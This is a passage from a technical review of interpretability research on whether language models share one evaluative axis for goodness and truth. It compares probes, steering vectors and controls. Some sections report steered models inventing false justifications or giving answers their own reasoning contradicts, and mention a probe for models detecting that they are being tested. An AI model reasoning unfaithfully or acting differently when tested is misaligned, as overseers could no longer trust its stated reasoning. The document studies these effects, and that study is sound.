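Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to three models and 24 datasets covering truth, gender classification and general language tasks. R² was above 0.93 in every condition, while for ordinary cosine it was as low as 0.06. They also proved why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, AUROC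 is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²).

With s = 1, AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. With s = 2, AUROC is 0.92 and the similarity is 0.71. Both quantities rise quickly and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The line bends near the top, where AUROC is close to its maximum of 1. At s = 4, AUROC is already 0.998, while the similarity is 0.89.

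The proof assumes that the reference probe is close to the best linear classifier for the new domain. When the researchers used a difference of means as the reference instead, R² fell to 0.79. A PC1 isn't trained to separate classes, so the Judgment Axis's correlation of 0.995 with the Objective Truth Axis can't be converted directly into an AUROC. But the correlation does mean that the Judgment Axis ranks the alphabet statements almost exactly as their own PC1 does, and so would separate them about as well.

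A correlation between scores shows whether two axes score a particular set of items alike. That may be all that matters for monitoring a model, since an axis built from opinions is a useful detector if it can also sort alphabet statements. The cosine measures whether the axes point in the same direction, which is closer to what the shared-axis account claims. It also matters for steering, which uses the whole vector, including the part along which the test items hardly vary.

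The axes are related but distinct, judging by their cosines. These have the overall pattern that Reblitz-Richardson calls integration and are far below that paper's 0.95 threshold for collapse. The correlations between scores suggest collapse only because they ignore the directions in which the test items don't differ. So far, the geometry fits the graded account better than a single shared axis, unless sampling error has greatly lowered the cosines.

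### Baselines for a fair comparison

Random directions are the obvious baseline for a cosine, but the baseline depends on the space they are drawn from, because two random directions are usually further from perpendicular in a space with fewer dimensions. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a vector for steering Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. When it drew random directions from the whole activation space, their cosines with this vector had a standard deviation of 0.014. When it drew them only from the space of the top eight principal components, the standard deviation was 0.338, and 5% of the cosines were above 0.574.

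The second baseline is more relevant to the Judgment Axis because PCA finds directions of high variance. The valence similarity of 0.556 in Qwen2.5-14B would fall below that threshold, and the truth similarity of 0.640 would only narrowly exceed it. These thresholds come from another model and another vector, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but 0.556 looks much less remarkable next to them than next to 0.014.

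Luo and colleagues also built random vectors from their own data. The original vector was an average of differences between paired examples, and they recomputed it after randomly flipping the signs of the differences. A quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The individual differences lay largely along one line, so their sum often pointed along it even with random signs. A control built from the same prompts can therefore retain much of the direction it is supposed to lack.

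Sampling error has the opposite effect, making two estimates of the same axis look different. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its patients into halves, estimates the same direction in each half, and treats the cosine between the two estimates as a practical ceiling. If two independent estimates of the Judgment Axis had a cosine of 0.8, and so did two of the Objective Truth Axis, we would expect a cosine of only about √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8 between estimates of the two axes, even if the true axes were identical. An observed cosine of 0.64 would then suggest a true cosine of about 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, so the axes would be closer than they look but still distinct.

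The halves must not share material. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), which tests directions for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba, keeps each topic within one half so that shared topics can't inflate the agreement. This would mean splitting the opinions by topic for the Judgment Axis and keeping all statements about the same pair of letters together for the Objective Truth Axis.

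Reblitz-Richardson used a more lenient method. For each moral concern, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times and retrained the probe each time. In OLMo-2 1B, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.80 with the original in the early layers and generally above 0.80 in the later layers. Each new sample shares many pairs with the original, so probes trained on separate halves of the data would probably agree less.

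Resampling the items doesn't test whether the direction depends on the prompt's wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) extracted directions for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. It combined six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, while keeping the task text the same. Directions from the same wording but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.3749, or about 68 degrees, although the concept was supposedly the same.

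By that standard, 0.64 between opinions and the alphabet is quite high. The comparison is loose, because Noël averaged activations over the whole prompt and used differences of means. Reading only the last token lowered the figure for different wordings slightly, to 0.3520. Lu and colleagues should therefore extract each axis with several wordings. If the truth axis represents something more general than the prompt, "true or false", "correct or incorrect" and "right or wrong" should give similar axes.

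Repeating the comparison with matched concepts unrelated to evaluation would test whether the similarity comes from the method itself. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts, including verb tense and grammaticality, contrasting each with the same set of neutral sentences. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.53, about the same as the similarities for the Judgment Axis. This average fell almost to zero when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences.

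A matched control for the Judgment Axis would keep the two-way choice but remove the evaluation. The model could classify words as plants or animals, or headlines as sport or business, with the answers split evenly. If the PC1 of such a task also had a cosine of about 0.6 or −0.6 with the Judgment Axis, the similarity would have little to do with what is good or true. A cosine near zero would rule out two-way choice as the explanation, but not a signal for "yes", because answers such as "plant" and "sport" don't express agreement.

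## Separating good and true from a yes answer

In every task that Lu and colleagues used to extract and compare their axes, the positive end of the axis corresponds to the favorable answer, such as supporting an opinion, labeling a word "Positive" or calling a statement "right". The same is true of the 0-to-9 ratings. The tasks might therefore share affirmation, a general signal that the model is about to approve, agree or say yes, rather than goodness or truth.

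The ratings already made it unlikely that the axis represents the letter A, and a direction for that letter wouldn't favor M (positive) over N (negative) in the headline task. But the prompts explain what each letter means, so a model could first choose the favorable answer and then look up its letter. Swapping the letters wouldn't rule this out, because "support" would still be the favorable answer. Steering along the axis had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", but this doesn't rule it out either, because neither word expresses agreement.

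### Whether the axis follows truth or the model's answer

The models made many mistakes on the alphabet statements, which makes it possible to distinguish what is true from what the model accepts. Lu and colleagues tested how well the scores on the axis predict the model's answer ("right" or "wrong") and how well they predict whether the statement is true. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is chance, and the accuracy of the model's answers.

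| Model (instruction-tuned) | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |

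In seven of the eight models, the scores predict the model's answer better than they predict whether the statement is true. The gap is very large in Qwen2.5-3B, which gets almost a third of the statements wrong. When this model mistakenly calls a statement "right", the statement's score is nearly always on the "right" side. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects the model's confidence, not whether the statement is correct, so "assent" is a better name for it than "truth".

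Some of the perfect figures are less impressive than they look. Mistral-7B was right on 51 of the 100 statements, about chance, although its scores separated true from false quite well, with an AUROC of 0.887. That can happen if the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Let f be the share of false statements that it called "right". Half of the statements were true, so an accuracy of 51% means that it called a share f + 0.02 of the true ones "right". If a cutoff on the scores divides the answers perfectly, as an AUROC of 1.000 implies, the AUROC for truth can be at most 1 − 0.98f + f². This bound reaches 0.887 only if f is below about 0.13 or above about 0.85. Mistral-7B must therefore have given the same answer to at least 87 of the 100 statements, so its AUROC of 1.000 compares a large group of answers with a very small one.

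Qwen2.5-72B is the exception. Its scores along the axis separated true from false statements almost perfectly, while its answers were right only 78% of the time. If the axis only measured how strongly the model favored the answer "right", the scores would predict its answers almost perfectly and the truth less well. In this model, at least, the activations along the axis contain information about the truth that some of its answers did not reflect.

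For the other seven, the results fit the model's answer better than the truth, but they can't distinguish accepting the statement from a yes signal. The prompt asks whether the statement is right or wrong, so accepting it always means giving the favorable answer.

### Crossing the content with the question

Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem called acquiescence, a tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this definition and an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. A common remedy is to word some questions so that "yes" endorses the content and others so that "yes" rejects it.

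To apply this to the axis, we ask two opposite questions about the same statement. To separate valence from assent, we also need statements that are true but unpleasant, or pleasant but false. Four prompts are enough to show how the predictions differ. The "assent" column refers to acceptance of the statement, and all predictions assume the model answers correctly.

| Prompt, to be answered "yes" or "no" | Answer | Valence | Assent | Plain yes signal |
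|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smallpox killed millions of people. Is this true?" | Yes | Low | High | High |
| "Smallpox killed millions of people. Is this false?" | No | Low | High | Low |
| "Doctors can cure every cancer. Is this true?" | No | High | Low | Low |
| "Doctors can cure every cancer. Is this false?" | Yes | High | Low | High |

Suppose the four projections, after subtracting their average, are 3, 1, −3 and −1. The effect of the statement is (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2, which is positive, so assent outweighs valence. The effect of answering "yes" is (3 − 1 + 3 − 1) / 4 = 1. The effect of the words "true" and "false" in the question is (3 − 1 − 3 + 1) / 4 = 0. An axis with these scores would mostly represent assent but would also contain a yes signal half as strong.

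In these prompts, valence and assent always have opposite signs, so an axis that represented both equally would show no effect of the statement. Because Lu and colleagues claim that their axis combines the two, a fair test would also need pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods. Using all eight combinations would let researchers estimate the effects of valence, assent and "yes" separately.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, used reversed questions to separate models' moral judgments from their bias toward "yes". They gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked about each act with opposite terms, such as "wrong?" and "right?". Let p be the share of replies that judge the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and q the same share when the question names "right". The judgment is (p + q) / 2, and the bias toward "yes" is (p − q)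 / 2. If p is 70% and q is 92%, the judgment is 81% and the bias is −11 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues found that the average bias on plain yes-or-no questions favored "no" in every combination of model and language. Some models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) had a much stronger bias toward "no". They answered "yes" only 15% to 20% of the time when asked whether an action was wise, and usually only 9% to 26% of the time when the question used a word like "unwise" or "mistake" instead. The same models therefore appear to rarely favor acting under the first wording but usually favor it under the others. A test of the axis that used only one wording would mix such biases into the result.

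The reversed question should use an opposite word rather than add "not", because a "yes" to a question like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" can mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't. When Huang and colleagues asked such questions, the opening "yes" or "no", read by a fixed rule, conflicted with the rest of the reply 31.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. Studies of truth directions, including *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), vary truth and negation independently, but they negate the statement rather than the question about it.

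### A value axis that reverses with the question

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) reversed the question in *The Value Axis*, but for a different axis. They study value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward an agent can expect from its current position. For a language model, this is roughly how likely its current approach is to succeed, so it has no direct connection to moral goodness.

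To find this axis in Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At a randomly chosen paragraph, the player discovers the rule, and from then on satisfies it on the first try. The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and subtracted the average activation before the token that satisfies the rule from the average activation after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, they subtracted the average before the dash from the average after it.

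At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the two parts with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 rules that weren't used to construct it. But the second part always comes later in the paragraph, so some of this separation could reflect a token's position, which makes the tests outside the game better evidence.

In one test, Qwen3-8B solved 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and was then asked "Do you think your answer is correct?" Projections onto the value axis were higher when it replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When the question used "incorrect" instead, projections were higher for "no". Both of these replies express confidence in the solution, so the axis follows that confidence rather than the word "yes". The average projection over the ten tokens before the reply also distinguished problems where the model usually expressed confidence from the others, with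 an AUROC above 0.75.

Steering gave the same result. Jiang and colleagues interrupted the model during 400 solutions and asked whether it would reach the correct answer. Steering toward high value made "yes" more common, but when they reversed the question, the same steering made "yes" less common. If the direction only represented a yes answer, steering would have made "yes" more common for both questions.

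The axis also affects how the model carries out tasks. Solutions in which the model changed course, with phrases like "Wait" or "Actually", had lower projections on average, and the projection dropped sharply just before the change. The model backtracked less when steered toward high value and more when steered toward low value. Across 225 programming problems, projections tended to be higher for correct code than for corrupted versions. The difference was clearest when the lines were shuffled, and smaller for bugs that left the code looking much the same. Steering toward high value also made the model write shorter programs with fewer comments.

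Another experiment suggests that the axis represents something narrower than how good something is. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list, and measured how often that word had the highest projection on the axis of all the options. In ten of these models, the rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word appeared in the model's response, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's prompt.

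They also steered the tokens of one option in the user's prompt, using the original model. The model chose that option about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. If the value axis represented how attractive an option is, steering toward high value should have made the model choose it more often.

A second direction from the same games, which Jiang and colleagues call the boundary axis, did affect the choice. It is the difference between the model's activations on the paragraph after the discovery and on the paragraph in which the discovery happens, before the player has received any positive feedback. Steering an option along this axis raised how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval,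 while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. Both axes come from one small model and one kind of game, so each may also reflect features of that game.

Confidence directions from other data behave similarly. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence direction as the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings. Steering along this direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as steering along a direction made from examples of backtracking. But the backtracking direction had less effect on stated confidence. In Qwen3-32B, the difference in stated confidence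 between positive and negative steering was 1.2 points for the backtracking direction and 4.3 points for the confidence direction.

Cheng and colleagues obtained similar directions with a scale from 1 to 100 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high". But all these prompts asked for confidence, so the larger number or "high" was always the favorable answer. Asking how much doubt the model had would reverse the question, making those answers unfavorable.

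Confidence and valence may also be hard to separate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained models to navigate a maze with emotionally neutral content. They extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, and the two were almost exactly opposite. The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering along it made models more uncertain and more likely to backtrack. The researchers describe the axis as an estimate of how well or badly the model is doing relative to its goals. If they are right, doubt about an answer and an unpleasant emotion could both lie toward the negative end of the axis.

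### A preference vector learned from choices

Another way to avoid the confound is to have the model choose between two tasks instead of answering yes or no. For *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues gave a model pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. The tasks included ordinary requests to chatbots, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the probability of choosing task A over task B as Φ(a − b), where a and b are their utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model chooses A 84% of the time.

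Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They also left one topic at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic. Across all these tests, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

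A probe could do well by learning, for example, that the model likes mathematics and then recognizing mathematics problems. To see how accurate this approach could be, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on embeddings from a separate text encoder. This probe was less accurate for both models, and the gap was wider for topics absent from the training data.

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the probe wasn't trained on truth labels. The test used 500 statements of each kind, all about facts both models knew. The gap between the average scores was about 1.9 times the typical spread within a group in Gemma and 1.27 times in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, the gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

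A direction for what the model likes also carries information about what is true, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' claim but could have other explanations. The statements appeared either as something the user wanted the model to say or as the model's own answer to a question. A helpful assistant prefers saying true things to false ones, so a preference signal would separate them even if the model represented truth itself along another direction. The text encoder also did about as well as the preference vector on this test, so the content of the text may be nearly enough to separate true statements from false ones.

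A stronger test keeps the content fixed and changes what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote a response that carried out each request. In Gemma, the preference vector scored the harmful responses 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When they told the model to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty, the harmful responses scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones. With the text encoder, the harmful responses scored 3.23 lower without the evil character and 1.01 lower with it.

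The vector therefore seems to measure how much the current character favors a request. It doesn't simply measure harmfulness by ordinary standards, because harmful requests remain harmful whichever character the model is playing. However, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's response. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at either position, the difference shrank toward zero without reversing.

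Milder changes of preference gave more consistent results. In both models, adding a sentence such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt changed the model's choices and the probe's scores together, with a correlation of about 0.95 for tasks on the relevant subject. Gilg and colleagues also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. Out of 50 tasks, the one relevant to that subject showed the largest difference in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

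In Gemma, the preference vector also controls choices. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average length, the model chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. A general yes signal couldn't explain this, because both tasks are in the same prompt and saying yes doesn't favor either one.

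The earlier report found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no firm preference. Much of the difference is probably because it used a probe from layer 31, while the later layer-by-layer comparison found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering barely changed the choices in a trial with only ten pairs of tasks.

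Gemma doesn't depend on this vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, the model made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time. Other directions also predicted preferences among familiar kinds of tasks, although they did much worse on new topics. The researchers therefore claim to have found a preference vector, but not the only one.

### What the axes could mean

Valence, assent, confidence and preference usually go together, but in some cases one member of any pair can be high while the other is low. A model that accepts a report of a disaster assents strongly to a statement with low valence. A model playing the evil character strongly prefers content that has low valence by ordinary standards.

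Lu and colleagues use the word "confidence" for something closer to assent. Suppose the model reads that "z" comes before "a" and is certain that this is wrong. It has very low assent to the statement but very high confidence in its own answer. Lu and colleagues' axis gives low scores to statements that the model rejects, including easy ones, so it can't be measuring confidence in the answer. Their second principal component is a better match for confidence, because it seems to reflect how strongly the model judges in either direction.

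The axes also differ in which of the decisive tests researchers have reported for them.

| Axis | Model | Source of the direction | Reversed question | Steering one option in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Opinions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Guessing games | Effect reverses | Model doesn't choose the option more often |
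| Boundary axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Guessing games | Not reported | Choice rises from 37.7% to 44.1% |
| Preference vector (Gilg and colleagues) | Gemma-3-27B | Choices between tasks | Not reported | Choice goes from about 1% to 99% when the other option gets the opposite push |

The last column suggests that models represent confidence in their own work separately from preference among options. This is evidence against a single evaluative axis, but the results come from different models, and choosing a word from a list is not much like choosing a task to complete. Only the contrast between the value axis and the boundary axis comes from one model.

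No one has run either test on the Judgment Axis. Lu and colleagues steer the model by adding the axis at every token of the prompt, which can't show whether steering changes how the model evaluates the content or how likely it is to answer favorably. So far, their results are consistent with the axis representing either agreement with the statement or simply a yes answer.

Measuring the angles between these axes would compare them more directly, but nobody seems to have published such measurements for the judgment, value and preference axes in one model. We can't calculate the angles from the existing directions, because the entries of an activation in Qwen3-8B don't correspond to those in Gemma-3-27B. Gilg and colleagues discuss the Valence-Assent Axis as closely related work but don't compare directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) makes the closest comparison, though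 a narrower one, by measuring the cosine between a valence direction based on emotions and a direction for positive and negative sentiment, both from the same Qwen model.

Someone could extract all the axes from Qwen3-8B at one layer and compare their angles and their scores on the same texts. Comparing only the angles could be misleading, as it can be with truth probes. When Gilg and colleagues trained separate preference probes for seven characters, the average cosine between the probes was only 0.09, yet each probe predicted the other characters' preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44.

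Statements that the model calls right and statements that it calls wrong need separate correlations between the Judgment Axis and value axis scores. If the Judgment Axis represents assent and the value axis represents confidence in the answer, the two scores should rise together among statements that the model calls right. Among statements that it calls wrong, greater confidence means less assent, so one score should rise as the other falls. If all the statements are pooled, these two patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

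## Steering one judgment with another's axis

To test whether an axis affects the model's answers, which comparing axes can't show, Lu and colleagues added the Judgment Axis to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and asked the model to judge headlines, words and facts. All these judgments should move under the shared-axis account but change little under the modular one.

At layer 28, the intervention adds aV to each activation, where V is the Judgment Axis and a is the strength of the push. The push is toward support when a is positive and toward opposition when a is negative.

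To choose the strengths, Lu and colleagues looked for the widest range around zero in which the model's average response to the value statements changed steadily in one direction, for both letters and ratings. They used zero, five evenly spaced strengths up to the top of this range, and five down to the bottom. They rescaled these 11 strengths to run from −1 to 1. The size of the push at a strength of 1 can therefore differ between models, and the pushes at −1 and 1 can differ in size within the same model.

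### From opinions to headlines and words

The first test used 175 news headlines. As the steering strength rose, the model judged the headlines more positively, with a slope of 0.734 when it answered with letters and 0.839 when it gave ratings. The slope for ratings of the value statements themselves was also 0.839.

Lu and colleagues probably measured both variables in standard deviations, which would make each slope a correlation. The slopes are too large to be changes in probability. Even if the probability were 0 at all five negative strengths and 1 at all five positive ones, the largest possible effect, the best-fitting line would have a slope of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 4.4 = 0.68, where 4.4 is the sum of the squared strengths. If the slopes are correlations, steering would account for about 54% of the variation in the letter answers and 70% of the variation in the ratings. So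 the responses follow the steering closely, but the slopes don't show how many verdicts changed.

In the second test, the model chose between two words, and the paper measured the difference between their logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each next token. The slope was 0.795 for 80 pairs of a favorable and an unfavorable word, such as "fair" and "unfair", and 0.03 for 20 neutral pairs. The slope for neutral pairs was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.198). Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.017 to 0.080, so the average effect on neutral pairs was probably no more than about a tenth of the effect on the favorable-unfavorable pairs.

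However, the near-zero average for neutral pairs could hide large effects in individual pairs. Every valenced pair has a favorable word, so the effects can add up. Neutral pairs have no such word, so a strong push toward "tea" in one pair could cancel a strong push away from "river" in another. The average absolute effect across pairs would be a better measure. Some valenced pairs are also very close to the original task. One is "support" and "oppose", the two stances the opinion prompts asked the model to choose between.

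### Steering the reasoning

Lu and colleagues also tested whether steering changes the reasons the model gives. In one task, the model judged statements about the alphabetical order of 30 pairs of words. In another, it answered 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as "Are toads frogs?" In the main version of both tasks, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

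To analyze true and false statements together, they defined alignment pressure as the steering strength multiplied by 1 if the correct answer is favorable and by −1 if it is not. Positive pressure thus means steering toward the correct answer. For example, steering at 0.8 gives a pressure of 0.8 on a true statement and −0.8 on a false one.

Accuracy depended strongly on the pressure, with logistic regression coefficients of 6.77 for alphabetical order and 6.01 for TruthfulQA. Without steering, the model got 95% of the alphabetical statements right, or odds of 19 to 1. If the fitted curve passes through that point, a pressure of −0.5 divides the odds by e^(0.5 × 6.77), or about 30, and accuracy falls to about 39%. By the same calculation, accuracy on TruthfulQA falls from 83% to about 20%.

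A plain yes signal would produce the same result, because pushing toward "right" helps on true statements and hurts on false ones. The reasoning is more informative. DeepSeek R1, a language model, graded whether the facts in the reasoning were correct and whether the reasoning supported the answer. Reasoning that met both conditions counted as sound. The table shows the factor by which the odds of each kind of failure, relative to sound reasoning, increase when the pressure falls by 1.

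| Failure | Facts | Supports the answer | Alphabetical order | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent hallucination | Wrong | Yes | 11 | 19 |
| Contradictory reasoning | Right | No | 8 | 15 |
| Incoherent hallucination | Wrong | No | 8 | 18 |

Lu and colleagues emphasize coherent hallucinations, which were the most common failure. They conclude that the axis "subordinates" reasoning, making the model generate arguments for a verdict it has already been pushed toward. But the odds of the other two failures rose by similar factors, and the credible intervals overlap. In contradictory reasoning, the steering changes the answer without producing arguments for it.

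The main example is the false statement that "ice" comes before "house", which a steered model justifies by writing that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. In the published transcripts, the effect of steering depends on the model. Qwen2.5-32B gives this justification at strengths of 0.8 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B makes the same mistake without steering, and slight steering toward "wrong" corrects it. Qwen2.5-14B answers correctly without steering, but at a strength of 0.8 its output correctly places "house" before "ice" and then gives the answer "right" anyway.

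Another transcript from Qwen2.5-14B suggests that weak steering can change the answer without changing the reasoning. When asked whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, the unsteered model gives a figure of about 43% of adults and answers "Yes". With steering at −0.2, it gives the same figure and states that this is more than 20%, but answers "No". At −1, it states that the share is below 20%, so its reasoning matches its answer.

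The grader, DeepSeek R1, seems reliable enough to detect broad shifts like these. Lu and colleagues compared its scores on 120 responses with those of two experts, using weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 for facts and 0.83 for logical consistency. It was only 0.62 for how well organized the reasoning was, but the categories don't depend on that score. These figures are slightly inflated, because Lu and colleagues left out the few responses on which the experts disagreed and used the same sample to choose the best of three graders. The responses came from Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, not the main model.

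In the last, open-ended task, the model critically evaluated 30 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and ended each evaluation with a one-sentence conclusion. A different grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rated the stance of the reasoning and of the conclusion from 1 to 7. On 30 responses, its ratings agreed almost perfectly with the experts' (intraclass correlations of 0.969 and 0.985).

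Steering moved the conclusion (slope 0.785) more than the reasoning (slope 0.467). In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that there was no empirical evidence that the number 8 brings wealth, and then concluded that the evidence supported the claim. In Qwen2.5-14B, 66.7% of the arguments were still sound at the strongest push toward opposition, but only 36.7% at the strongest push toward support. Part of this gap may arise because eight of the 30 statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the flat-earth theory, and are hard to support with a sound argument.

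Steering along an axis specific to one task can also produce false rationales. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, extracted a separate yes-or-no direction for each of four tasks, including judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They took each direction from activations just before the model began to reason. Steering along it often reversed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

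The four directions may overlap, so this doesn't rule out a shared axis, but a direction built for a single task is enough to produce both kinds of failure. Cox and colleagues also point out that they steered every token the model generated, including the answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from changing the answer directly, and stopping the steering before the answer would show how much.

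### Would other directions do the same?

Lu and colleagues chose the range of strengths because the model's responses to the value statements changed steadily within it. Steering was therefore bound to move those responses, so the slope of 0.839 for value ratings is partly circular evidence. The transfer to headlines is better evidence, because they didn't use headlines to choose the range. It may not be completely independent, since in preliminary experiments on layers they measured the effect of steering on "the test tasks", which could include the headlines.

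The rule for choosing the range is also easy to satisfy. For small pushes in any direction, the average response changes roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, so almost any direction will have some range in which the response rises or falls steadily. The importance of the result depends on whether other directions, given the same treatment, would move headlines as much as the Judgment Axis does.

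The paper reports no steering with random or variance-matched directions. Its description of its public repository lists datasets, prompts and model responses, but no control directions.

How much a steering vector outperforms random directions depends heavily on which random directions it is compared with. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, adjusting the strength of every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. Their steering vector moved the score by 4.23. Among random directions from the whole activation space, 95% moved it by less than 2.35. Among random directions from the space of the top eight principal components, 95% moved it by less than 3.84.

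As with cosines, the second comparison is the fairer one for the Judgment Axis. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed replacing uniformly random directions with ones that vary as real activations do. Steering vectors can hold up in comparisons with matched controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), vectors for a range of behaviors produced an average gain of 0.124, while three kinds of control stayed near zero: vectors of the same length, vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors with the same effect on unrelated prompts.

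### Separate modules with a shared output

Even if the Judgment Axis steered judgments better than every random direction, the model could still evaluate truth and sentiment separately. Suppose it computes a score for each along perpendicular directions, and a later layer copies whichever score is relevant to the question into a common answer signal. The model gives the favorable answer when this signal is above zero. A false statement and a gloomy headline might each produce a signal of −1. Adding 2 to the signal raises both to 1, so the model answers that the statement is right and the headline is positive. Adding 2 to the truth score instead would change only the answer about the statement. If the Judgment Axis is the answer signal, steering along it will transfer between tasks even though the two evaluations are separate.

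Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested a similar possibility in four of the eight models that Lu and colleagues used. They built steering vectors from situations in which a behavior is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If "expected" moves from C to A, a vector that represents the meaning should now steer the model toward A, while one that represents the answer letter should still steer it toward C.

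With the original letters, steering widened the gap between the log-likelihoods of the two answers by 4.63. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, the original letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13. The gain for the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so the vectors mostly affected the choice of letter rather than meaning. Gao and colleagues then isolated the part of each vector that lay along directions that directly influence the choice of letter. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%.

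Whether the vectors followed the letters of the answers or their meaning depended on layer depth and token position. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters, but three quarters of the way through, they clearly followed letters. The layers that Lu and colleagues chose lie between 42% and 74% of the way through their models, with layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B at about 60%. When Gao and colleagues extracted the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. Lu and colleagues extracted their axis after the answer instructions, where the letter effect was strong.

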